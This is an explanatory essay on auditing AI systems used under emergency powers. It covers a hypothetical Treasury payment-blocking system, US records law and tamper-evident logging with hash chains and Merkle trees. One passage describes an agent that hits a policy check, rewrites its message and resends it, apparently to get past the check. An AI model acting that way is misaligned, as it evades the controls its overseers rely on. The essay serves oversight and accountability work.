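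The courts moved quickly by their own standards. Two trial courts ruled against the government in May 2025, and the Supreme Court expedited the case and heard argument that November. But the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals. The president kept changing the rates, at one point bringing the total on most Chinese goods to 145%. Importers also faced the separate problem of recovering what they had paid.

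IEEPA allows the president to "regulate" imports, and six justices agreed that this does not include taxing them. Three of the six, including Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it hands over powers of great economic or political importance. They rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt because their purpose is to give the president flexibility. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

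The Court did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were emergencies. Roberts observed that the government considered its declarations unreviewable, and that under the government's reading of the law, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. He took this as a reason to doubt that Congress had meant the law to cover tariffs, but left open whether courts may review a declaration.

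Procedure caused problems even for the challengers who won. The two small businesses whose case gave the ruling its name had won in a Washington trial court, but the Supreme Court ordered their suit dismissed because only the specialist trade court could hear it. The ruling rested on a second case, which five other businesses and 12 states had brought in that court.

Some scholars want courts to go further. Elena Chachko, writing on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, proposes that courts presume a broad emergency statute grants no new powers when a more specific law already covers the subject. That presumption would have counted against the tariffs, since Congress has passed several detailed tariff laws with caps and time limits.

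The tariff ruling would help much less against an AI system that blocks payments. IEEPA explicitly lets the president prohibit transfers of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the tenant would have to argue that this payment had nothing to do with the foreign network. The justices could decide the tariff case by reading a statute, but a judge in the tenant's case would need to know what data the system had used and why it had found a match.

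### Can law restrain an executive in a crisis?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legal checks cannot bind the executive in a crisis. The executive knows more than legislators or judges and can act faster, so Congress hands it broad powers and courts defer until the danger has passed. A stricter law passed in calmer times does not solve the problem, because someone has to enforce it under the same pressures in the next crisis. On this view, the failure of the six-monthly reviews was predictable.

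Posner and Vermeule think that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more effectively than law does. A president whom people distrust will struggle to win support even for sensible measures, and so has a reason to show good faith, for instance by disclosing information. A published log could show good faith even if no court ever read it.

Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg reached a different conclusion in *The Bound Executive* (2021). They surveyed more than a hundred countries' legal responses to the COVID-19 pandemic, looking at which powers governments used and whether other institutions constrained them. They found that legislatures, courts and regional governments were active in many countries. In Israel, for example, the government used emergency regulations in March 2020 to let the security service track the phones of infected people. About six weeks later, the Supreme Court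 ruled that the tracking could not continue without legislation.

This is good evidence that courts and legislatures do not always give way, but weaker evidence of how much they restrain governments, because a court can hear many challenges and still uphold nearly everything. The pandemic was also unusually favourable to outside scrutiny because infection figures were public, lockdowns affected almost everyone, and the measures lasted long enough for people to challenge them. Posner and Vermeule relied heavily on the American response to terrorism, in which much of the evidence was secret and the government's targets had few political allies.

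The payment case looks more like counterterrorism than a pandemic lockdown because the intelligence is secret, blocked payers don't know about one another, and the programme is over in a month. Publishing the log would make it a little more like a lockdown, since payers could discover that thousands of others had the same complaint.

### Where a log would help

Lack of information is the obstacle a log addresses most directly. A congressional committee with access to the Treasury's log could see how many payments the system had blocked, at which banks and on what grounds. A judge could see the data behind a single block without waiting for officials to reconstruct it.

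Lack of time is harder to overcome, because someone has to read the log. At ten minutes an entry, reading all 200,000 would take one person about 16 years of full-time work. Four staff could check a random sample of 400 entries in about two days. That would be enough to distinguish a system that was wrong 1% of the time from one that was wrong 10% of the time, provided the entries contained enough information to reveal errors. But Congress would have to assign the staff before the emergency, and its record on the six-monthly reviews gives little reason to expect that it would.

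In the most prominent disputes, Congress has lacked the will or the power to act. The border wall and the tariffs were public, and members knew what they were voting on. Majorities in both chambers opposed the wall emergency in 2019 but fell short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and a log of every construction contract would not have changed that.

Even a simple majority can be fragile, as a 2026 debate over war powers showed. In June both chambers of Congress passed a resolution against the president's war in Iran, and the White House said the resolution had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). Within days Trump berated Republican senators at a meeting, and they rejected a war powers resolution in a late-night vote held to appease him (ABC News, *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump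 berates them*, 2026), although they did not lack information about the war.

A more direct remedy would be to change what happens when Congress does nothing. Goitein proposes that every emergency end after 30 days unless Congress approves it, so a president would need a majority in both chambers instead of a third of one. The proposal would also require approval of IEEPA sanctions, possibly as a package, and add separate protections for Americans affected by them. The president could veto this reform too, and Diamond expects Trump would. Even if it became law, the system in the payment case would have blocked 200,000 payments by the time the 30 days ran out.

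## What a record of an AI action must contain, and which laws require it

Four staff could check 400 of the Treasury's 200,000 blocks in about two days, but only if each log entry held enough information for them to recognise a mistake. If an entry gave just a time, an account number and an amount, they could see that the system had blocked a payment but not whether it should have. Researchers have worked out fairly well what an entry needs, but the law is less developed. European and American rules call for some records of AI use but mostly don't list what those records must contain, and since April 2026 the US Justice Department has maintained that Congress has no power to regulate the president's records.

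### A complete entry

The table lists ten fields, the question each one helps a reviewer answer, and what it might contain for one blocked payment in the hypothetical payment case. The payment is a tenant's rent, the $1,840 transfer that the system stopped at 3.12 on the ninth night. The match score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a payment resembles the foreign network's known payments.

| Field | Question for the reviewer | Entry for block 54,217 |
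|---|---|---|
| Legal power cited | Does a statute permit this kind of action? | IEEPA, 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(1)(A)(ii): bank payments involving a foreign interest |
| Order in force | Had the president used that power against this target? | Executive order on the power-station attacks, section 1; in force on day 9 |
| Model version and settings | Which system acted, and how readily did it block? | Model 3.2, configuration 17; blocks at a match score of 0.80 or more |
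| Instructions given | What had officials told the system to do? | Instruction set 6: block payments to the network or on its behalf |
| Data consulted | What evidence did it have? | Payment message; 14 months of account history; intelligence report 212 (classified, stored separately) |
| Tool calls | What steps did it take? | Searched account history; compared recipient with network list (score 0.83); sent block command twice because the first timed out |
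| Human approval or override | Did anyone agree to the action or stop it? | None required, none given; duty officer 31 on shift |
| Action taken | What did the system do, and when? | Blocked a transfer of $1,840 at 03:12:44 on day 9 |
| Person affected | Who was harmed, and who should hear about it? | Payer 7731 and recipient 2096 (names in a restricted file) |
| Outcome | Was the action right, and what followed? | Added later: payer objected on day 12; an official released the payment on day 26 as a false match |

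The legal power and the order need separate fields because IEEPA may permit a block that the president's order does not cover, such as one on a payment to another foreign group. If nobody approved the block, the approval field needs to contain "none", because a reviewer could not tell from a blank field whether nobody had approved the block or nobody had recorded the approval.

The original entry cannot include the outcome, since at 3.12 nobody knew that the match was false. The system would have to add a second entry that points back to the first. Without the second entry, the Treasury could not count its mistakes, and a reviewer would not learn that the rent arrived 17 days late.

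Recording so much about people's payments creates a privacy problem. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, suggest keeping hashes (short fingerprints of the data) and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under tighter access controls. This works only as long as somebody keeps the fuller records, because a reviewer with only the hash of intelligence report 212 cannot judge whether the report justified the block.

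The Singapore Consensus, the research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists auditability, traceable identity and human oversight as three of its ten principles for managing AI agents. Under these principles, a developer should be able to tell what happened, which agent acted and who supervised it. The principles apply to AI agents in general, and most companies that run agents do not act under emergency orders, so a government would have to add the emergency order and the legal power behind it to its records.

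A log may also keep the system's reasoning trace, although a trace can misstate why a model acted.

### When a missing field makes a rule uncheckable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for a sound audit of an AI agent. An auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. An agent can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other four, so even a log of every action can be of little use.

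For the first condition they use two measures:

- Coverage = relevant actions that appear in the log ÷ all relevant actions
- Fidelity = the average share of the necessary fields that the log holds for each action it covers

If the Treasury logged all 200,000 blocks but filled in only five of the ten fields, coverage would be 1 and fidelity 0.5. Officials could truthfully tell Congress that they had recorded every block.

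A log with high fidelity can still lack the field a reviewer needs. Suppose the Treasury's own rules require an official to approve any block above $10,000, and the log has every field except the one for approvals. Its fidelity is then 0.9. A reviewer can find every block above $10,000 but cannot tell whether an official approved any of them, and logging more blocks in the same format would not help. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that appears in none of the relevant entries, the rule is undecidable, meaning that the log shows neither compliance nor violation.

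A government should therefore write the rules for a system first and derive the log fields from them. A log that engineers design for fixing faults will probably include tool calls and error messages, because engineers need those, but they have no particular reason to record which section of an executive order the system was applying.

The steps leading up to an action matter for a similar reason. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text, and sends it after a human approves the second version. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was trying to get around the check. In the payment case, the system might look up the same recipient under five different spellings until one search produces a score above 0.80. An entry with only the last search would make the match look much stronger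 than it was.

These methods work for what the researchers call structural policies, which software can check, such as "tool X requires prior approval". A rule like "block payments made on the network's behalf" needs a person to judge what "on behalf" means, and good record fields can only give that person the evidence.

Detailed logging also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report on a program that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls, checks it against policy and writes a protected record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. The researchers built the program themselves and have not yet carried out a full audit of a single working system, so the result shows that such recording is feasible, but a government's version might be slower. Even a much slower version could keep up with a system that blocks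 one payment every 13 seconds.

### Changes to instructions and settings

The entry for block 54,217 records the threshold as 0.80 but not who chose it. Suppose an official had lowered it from 0.90 at 4.40 the previous afternoon. The rent payment scored 0.83, so it would have gone through a day earlier, and the official had more to do with the block than anything the system did at 3.12. At the average rate of blocking, the new threshold would apply to nearly 150,000 of the 200,000 blocks. Each of those entries could be accurate and complete, and someone who read them all would still not find the decision to lower the threshold.

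The design by Ojewale and colleagues puts changes to a system in the same timeline as its use. Software adds an event whenever someone changes the model, its standing instructions, its settings or the group of people it applies to. Officials add events for their own decisions, including approvals and waivers of the usual controls. Each decision event records the person responsible, the reason, what the decision covers, any limits on it and the supporting documents.

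The log entry for the threshold change might read: "Day 8, 16:40. Configuration 16 replaced by 17; threshold lowered from 0.90 to 0.80. Requested by official A, approved by official B. Reason: two payments reached the network on day 7. Tested on 500 past payments. No expiry date." A reviewer could count the blocks with scores from 0.80 up to 0.90, find out how many were false matches, and ask official B whether two missed payments had justified those false matches. The reviewer could also ask why the change had no expiry date, since emergency measures tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have passed.

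Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with an imaginary bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators have to find out which version of the assistant was running, what instructions it had, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix and, if so, on whose authority. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads.

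The design allows rules about the log itself. For example, a version for high-risk uses could require an approval event before any deployment event, so that software could immediately flag configuration 17 if nobody had approved it.

Nian and colleagues object that these events cover a model's training, deployment and monitoring but omit much of what an agent does while it is running, such as its tool calls and retries. That is a fair description of the design, so the two proposals complement each other. The payment case needs records of each block and each change, linked by the configuration number. Even then, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, the log records the order of events, not their causes. If false matches rose after day 8, the new threshold would be the obvious explanation, but a faulty batch of intelligence might have arrived on the same afternoon.

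### The European Union's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Ojewale and colleagues say the purpose is to let regulators verify that a system operated as intended and met its legal obligations. The high-risk category includes listed uses in law enforcement, migration and access to public benefits.

The article lists the purposes the logs should serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in operation, and mostly leaves the choice of fields to the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.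 These items cover several rows of the table, including the data consulted and the human check, but not the legal power or the outcome.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, including public bodies that use the systems. Other laws can require longer. Six months is short for reviewing an emergency. In the American payment case, officials under a six-month minimum could lawfully delete the log before the first spending report to Congress was due.

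Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so when they take effect depends on whether that amendment was adopted, and in what form.

The Act's security exclusion is a more lasting limit. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army, a ministry or a private company. A European version of the payment system, aimed at a foreign network that attacks power stations, might well be excluded. A finance ministry could therefore have to keep logs for an ordinary law enforcement system but not for the one it set up for the emergency.

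### American rules for agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued rules for the AI uses that federal agencies class as "high-impact". Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and give those affected a way to appeal. The rules do not require a log of every action, and they exempt AI in national security systems, as the European law does.

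An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements for a particular system, but must state in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and report each one to the budget office. An official in a crisis could easily claim the second ground, and might be right, because a month of testing would use up all of a 30-day programme. But urgency is a poor reason to waive logging, which takes milliseconds.

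Records law comes closer to a general duty. The Federal Records Act of 1950 governs what agencies must keep, and the National Archives and Records Administration advises them on applying it. According to Wilkinson's (2026) summary of the Archives' guidance in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, agencies should keep a record of AI use and its results if they rely on AI in making decisions, use it to conduct official business or incorporate it into an agency system. Each agency decides when use for personal convenience becomes official, which Wilkinson calls a gray area.

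The payment system would fall on the official side of that line, since it carries out government business every time it blocks a transfer. A Treasury lawyer's exchange with a chatbot about whether the order covered a certain charity would be harder to classify. It should be a record if the lawyer used the answer, but the agency might decide it was only a convenience if the lawyer checked the order and reached the same view independently. Even where the guidance clearly applies, "AI use and its results" need not include the threshold or the data consulted.

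### The Presidential Records Act

None of these agency rules covers the president, who signs the emergency order and may give the most important instructions. Until 2026, the law on presidential records was settled. Presidents traditionally owned their papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026). After resigning in 1974, Richard Nixon made an agreement that would have sent his Oval Office tapes and more than 40 million pages of records to California and eventually allowed the tapes to be destroyed. Congress passed a law to take possession of the tapes and records, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1977 in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*.

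The Presidential Records Act of 1978 extended public ownership to the records of all later presidents. A president must ensure that official activities, deliberations, decisions and policies are "adequately documented" and must preserve the records. The president may dispose of them only in narrow circumstances. The incumbent has exclusive control of the records while in office, and they then go to the National Archives. Public access begins no sooner than five years after the presidency ends, and some categories can be withheld for up to 12 years. Jimmy Carter signed the Act without constitutional objection, and no president before Trump's second term disputed that it applied.

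On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch by custom treats as binding, concluded that the Act was unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates". Later that month, Schiff (2026) and fellow senators wrote to the White House Counsel, noting that the White House Counsel's office had requested the opinion and that the White House had quickly issued a new memorandum on preserving records. They took this to mean that ending compliance was a priority. According to a news story carried by KJLH, the White House replied that under its new policy "important records will be preserved". The Act is not limited to important records, and the White House would presumably decide which records are important.

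The Office of Legal Counsel relied heavily on history. Presidents had controlled their papers for some two centuries without interference from Congress, which the office took as a sign that Congress had no power to interfere. It considered and rejected each possible source of such a power. In its view, for example, Congress's power to regulate agencies does not extend to the presidency. It distinguished the 1977 ruling, which it also thought was wrong, on the grounds that the Nixon law covered one identified set of materials in extraordinary circumstances, while the 1978 Act permanently covers every president.

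The Congressional Research Service sets out several replies to the opinion. The Supreme Court said in 1977 that Congress had authority to preserve presidential materials. The Constitution also lets Congress make rules for property belonging to the United States, and the opinion did not address that clause. The property argument is a little circular, because the records belong to the United States only if Congress had the power to say so in 1978. Nixon's papers had been his own, and the government eventually paid his estate $18 million for them. But later presidents have taken office knowing that their official papers would be public property.

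A stronger reply is that the Act gives Congress little access to the president's papers, though the opinion treats it as a means of getting them. Congress has no right under the Act to an incumbent's records and only limited access to a former president's, subject to claims of privilege. If that access were unconstitutional, a court could strike it out and leave the duty to preserve records in place, as a clause in the Act provides.

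### The injunction and the appeal

The American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight sued on 6 April. They asked the federal court in Washington to declare the Act lawful, stop agencies from relying on the opinion, and order Trump to comply (Scarcella, 2026, *Historians, watchdog group sue Trump to preserve White House records*). Another watchdog, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, also sued.

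On 20 May Judge John Bates granted an injunction, effective 26 May, ordering the White House Office, the National Security Council, the US DOGE Service and all advisers to the president to comply fully with the Act (DRG News, 2026). They must preserve all presidential and vice-presidential records, and may not create or send such records through text or disappearing-message accounts without copying them to an official account. DRG News does not list the president among those bound, so the order would apply more clearly to an adviser who typed questions into a chatbot for him than to the president typing his own.

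The government appealed. The plaintiffs filed their response on 19 August (American Oversight, *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion*, 2026). A week later, lawmakers, national security veterans and former US archivists filed three briefs supporting the injunction (American Oversight, *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court*, 2026).

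Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 16 October. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reports that the administration argued in its court papers that keeping all these records burdens the White House and could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president. Automatic logging would remove most of the burden but might make advisers even less candid, because they would know that the system kept every question they asked it.

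John Bellinger, a former National Security Council lawyer, told NPR that Bush's staff had sometimes needed Bill Clinton's papers to find out what he and foreign leaders had said to each other. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who also served under Bush, thought Congress could probably pass a more careful records law. He doubted that the groups had standing to sue and believed the administration wanted the case to reach the Supreme Court.

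The judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his work documents would end, according to the summary of Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. A limited search in December 2026 found no ruling, and tough questioning does not reliably predict one.

### The president's reported use of Grok

The dispute soon extended to AI. On 28 October 2026 Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump about his reported use of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Their letter (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026) states that any prompts he, his staff or his advisers have submitted to chatbots while carrying out official duties, and the answers they received, belong to the United States and must be preserved. It names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well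 as Grok.

Raskin and Garcia also asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. Wilkinson lists the subjects as the White House's rules for keeping chatbot inputs and outputs, its contracts with suppliers, how it detects non-compliance, cybersecurity, access to the data, and any past incidents that had raised concerns. As minority members, the two could not compel anyone to give the briefing.

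The account of the president's chatbot use comes from a TIME report earlier that month. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) attributes it to an official who was present in December 2025 when Trump met Musk in the Oval Office and spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured President Nicolás Maduro, and Grok reportedly replied that many would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro a few weeks later. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

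The letter to Trump says he consulted Grok but not Congress about the deployment, which is more than this evidence shows. According to the House Democrats' Litigation Task Force, Raskin and Garcia led a brief with other House Democrats against the administration in the records appeal, so they are not neutral on whether the Act binds him. But they are asking for the conversation itself, which is the only thing that could show whether Grok had any influence. If Trump had already approved the operation when he asked Grok, the timestamp would count in his favour.

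Raskin and Garcia cite two other reports. In one, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship before officials discovered that an intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. In the other, overreliance on AI contributed to a US strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children. Both accounts come from news organisations, and neither shows that Grok was involved.

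The Oval Office conversation was at most advice, not an AI action, because Grok did not carry out the capture, but it raises much the same records question. The Act covers documents that the president creates or receives while carrying out official duties, which seems to include a question about a military operation and the answer to it. Questions about his legacy could be harder to classify, because the Act excludes purely private records.

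Even a complete transcript would lack two of the ten fields, the exact model version and the standing instructions in force that day. The company that runs Grok holds both, and they can change an answer a good deal. Raskin and Garcia blame changes that Musk made to Grok for a July 2025 episode in which it called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Adolf Hitler. A preservation order addressed only to the White House would not cover the company's records of such changes.

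A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, according to The Korea Times. This offers limited reassurance because the administration also maintains that the Act is not valid law. The injunction requires preservation for now, but a higher court could lift it.

### Where the log is kept

The Justice Department's opinion does not directly threaten the Treasury's log, because the log would be an agency record and the Office of Legal Counsel treated Congress's power over agencies as a separate matter. The Treasury could not cite the opinion to justify deleting 200,000 entries.

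A president could avoid the agency rules, however, by running the system from the National Security Council or another White House office, which would make the log a presidential record. If the opinion is right, the president could then destroy the log. Otherwise, the president would have to keep it but would control it until the end of the term, and the public would wait at least five more years to see it.

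The threshold decision raises the same problem even if the system stays at the Treasury. The log might show that official B approved configuration 17, when the real instruction came in a conversation at the White House. The records of that conversation would be presidential records, and a reviewer tracing responsibility upwards would run out of evidence before reaching that instruction.

Congress might do better to make record-keeping a condition of the emergency power itself. IEEPA gives the president authority over payments that he would not otherwise have, and Congress could allow AI systems to be used under that authority only if an agency runs them and logs every instruction, including those from the White House. One of the opinion's objections to the Presidential Records Act is that it "restricts rather than empowers the President". That objection would be weaker against a condition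 on a power that Congress had chosen to give.

A president could still refuse to comply and leave others to sue. In 2026 the plaintiffs sued within a week and won quickly, but the injunction did not take effect until 55 days after the Justice Department's opinion.

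## How a log can show that it has been altered

An order to preserve records protects whatever they contain on the day it takes effect. In the 55 days before the 2026 injunction, anyone in control of a log could have edited it. In the payment case, suppose the Treasury has released the tenant's rent because the match was false, and an official wants the mistake to look more reasonable. The official opens the entry for block 54,217 and changes the match score from 0.83 to 0.97. The entry still has all ten fields, and someone reading it a year later has no reason to doubt it.

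Cryptographers developed ways to make changes to a log detectable in the 1990s, and their methods now require little enough computation to apply to every action an AI system takes. The methods work only if someone outside the operator's control holds a small piece of data from before the change. In an emergency the operator is the government, so choosing that outsider is the hardest part of the design.

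### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same data always produce the same hash. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the SHA-256 hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

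If a congressional committee had received the hash of entry 54,217 on day 9, it could catch the official by hashing the entry again and comparing the results. To do this for every block, the committee would have to keep 200,000 hashes. A hash chain reduces them to one. The system computes a link for each entry from the entry itself and the link before it, where H is the hash function:

- Link 1 = H(entry 1)
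- Link n = H(link n − 1, entry n)

The last link therefore depends on every entry in the log. Changing one score changes link 54,217 and all 145,783 links after it.

The official can recompute those links. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library for AI-assisted work, recorded chained events at about 22 microseconds each on a 2.8 GHz processor. At that speed the official could rebuild the rest of the chain in just over three seconds. The new chain would be consistent, so only someone who had kept an old link could detect the change.

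Chains are also weak at the end, because no later link depends on the last entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted events at ten positions in a chain of 10,000 events. Their software detected the changes at every position except the final event. In a short test of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, the log exposed edited entries and forged signatures but not the deletion of the last entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

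Checking a chain is also slow. To confirm that block 54,217 belongs to it, a reviewer would have to work through every later entry, and those entries describe other people's payments.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, speeds up checking by joining hashes in pairs. In a log of eight entries, A to H, the system hashes each entry to get eight hashes, a to h. It joins a with b and hashes the pair to get ab, then does the same to get cd, ef and gh. It pairs and hashes these four to get abcd and efgh, and then pairs and hashes those two to get a single hash called the root. The root is a commitment, which means that publishing it fixes the content of all eight entries without revealing any of them.

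Suppose the tenant's payment is entry C, and a reviewer already holds the root. To prove that C is in the log, the Treasury has to supply only three hashes: d, ab and efgh.

| Reviewer has | Treasury supplies | Reviewer computes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry C | Nothing | c |
| c | d | cd |
| cd | ab | abcd |
| abcd | efgh | The root |

If the result matches the root the reviewer already holds, entry C was in the log when the Treasury published that root. This check is an inclusion proof. If the official had changed the score in C, the reviewer would compute a different c and end with a different root. To hide the change, the official would have to find substitute hashes that still produced the old root, which nobody knows how to do.

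Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 200,000 is less than 2 to the power of 18 (262,144), a proof for any of the Treasury's blocks needs at most 18 hashes. At 32 bytes each, these take up at most 576 bytes, about the size of four text messages.

Few logs contain an exact power of two. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a 2021 specification for public logs of website certificates, define the root for any number of entries n:

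- For one entry: root = H(0, entry)
- For more than one: root = H(1, root of the first k entries, root of the rest), where k is the largest power of two smaller than n

For the Treasury's log, k is 131,072, which leaves 68,928 entries on the other side. The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of joined hashes as an entry.

The tenant could use an inclusion proof too, and would see only hashes of other people's payments. But Beshane (2026) points out in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that a hash hides data only if the data are hard to guess. Someone who knew most of a neighbouring entry could try every likely amount until the hash matched. The Treasury could prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

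### Proving that a later log extends an earlier one

A log's root changes every time someone adds an entry, so a reviewer uses a consistency proof to check that the new root covers the old entries unchanged.

Suppose the Treasury published a root when the log held six entries, A to F. That root was the hash of abcd joined with ef. After G and H arrive, the new root is the hash of abcd joined with efgh. The Treasury supplies three hashes: abcd, ef and gh. The reviewer joins and hashes abcd with ef, which should give the old root. The reviewer then does the same with ef and gh to get efgh, and with abcd and efgh to get the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries must be identical in both logs, because the same abcd and ef went into both calculations.

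According to Laurie and colleagues, such a proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries. For 200,000 entries, the limit is 19 hashes, or 608 bytes.

The Treasury could publish a root every hour, or 720 over the month, each covering about 278 new blocks. The system blocked the rent payment at 3.12 on the ninth night, so the four o'clock root would be the first to cover it. An official would have had about three-quarters of an hour to change the score without leaving evidence. Publishing a root every minute would reduce this to seconds.

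### Forward integrity

Much of the early work on secure logs dealt with an intruder who takes over a trustworthy machine, steals the secret key it uses to authenticate entries, and rewrites the log to hide the intrusion. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a property called forward integrity, which means that an intruder who steals the key can forge entries made after the theft but cannot change earlier ones without detection.

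A simple way to make alterations detectable is to keep changing the key used to tag log entries. The machine and a trusted outsider start with the same secret key. The machine combines the key with each entry to compute a tag, which nobody can produce without the key. Every hour, the machine replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. The outsider can repeat these steps from the original key to check all the tags. Someone who steals the key on day 20 can hash it to get the keys for later hours, but cannot work backwards to the keys used on the ninth night.

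*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) described a method that takes little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading earlier entries. That protection would matter for a log of bank payments.

Forward integrity would help if a department kept honest records until day 20, when new officials took over and wanted to rewrite them. A department that planned to cheat from the start could defeat it by secretly saving every old key. Anyone who obtained the outsider's copy of the original key could also forge the whole log.

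### Logs with an untrusted operator

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, dropped the assumption that the operator starts out honest. In their design, clients send events to the log, and the operator signs a new root after each one. Clients must pass each root to the auditors immediately, so that a client cannot later help the operator replace it. The auditors check the roots by requesting consistency proofs between them, and they also request inclusion proofs for particular entries.

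The larger the log, the more data an inclusion proof saves compared with a hash chain. For 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach produced an inclusion proof of 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Their prototype logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. At that rate, logging the Treasury's whole month of blocks would take less than two minutes.

The tree can also support searches. Each joined hash can carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment. If the committee asked for every blocked payment above $10,000, the Treasury could skip a branch whose largest payment was $4,000, and the committee could verify that the branch contained nothing relevant. The same technique lets an operator delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else. A government could use it to erase the payment data of people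 it had wrongly blocked without casting doubt on the rest of the log.

"Tamper-evidence requires auditing," Crosby and Wallach write, because an operator who knows that nobody will examine a root can change the entries beneath it. They assume at least one incorruptible auditor, though the auditors can divide the work. Congress has a poor record of reviewing emergencies every six months, but these checks don't require members to meet. A program can request a proof every hour and alert someone if the proof fails.

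### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is the main precedent for using such logs on a large scale. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. A careless or compromised authority might issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal. To expose such mistakes, authorities submit their certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which browsers can require before they accept the certificate.

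The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested and then get those revoked, though the logs do not prevent an authority from issuing a bad certificate. Zhang (2026) writes in *Right to History* that the logs protect billions of certificates. Operators have run them for more than a decade, and transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* describes newer logs for software and AI models.

Incentives contribute a lot to this success. An authority loses business if browsers reject its certificates, and a bank has good reason to look for impostors. In a similar system for blocked payments, banks would refuse any blocking order that lacked a signed receipt from the log. Banks normally cannot refuse the Treasury, so Congress would have to write that condition into the law. The public also could not browse the log as it can browse certificates, because payments are private.

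Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator of one of these public logs can still evade the checks by showing different versions of the log to different users. Their specification therefore treats each log as a trusted third party and leaves a solution to other work.

### What it costs to log an AI agent

Several teams have built tamper-evident logs for AI agents and measured the delay. Nian and colleagues reported 8.3 milliseconds, which includes a network round trip and policy checks as well as a signed, hash-chained record. Beshane built a log for policy decisions, such as whether to allow a request, and Zhang built one for agents on personal computers. Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded fields including each action's purpose, approval and effects, and published root hashes on a blockchain.

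| System | Test conditions | Median delay per action | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | 1,000 intercepted tool calls | 8.3 ms | – |
| Beshane | Apple M4 Pro, four threads, 2,048-byte prompts | 0.14 ms, or 16 ms when waiting for the disk | – |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 10,000 synthetic events, repeated 30 times on an Apple computer with 16 GB of memory | 0.048 ms, against 0.020 ms for a plain log | 512 bytes per event, against 272 |
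| Zhang | 200 actions of each type on an Intel i7 desktop | 0.7 to 1.3 ms | 448 bytes per inclusion proof at 10,000 entries |

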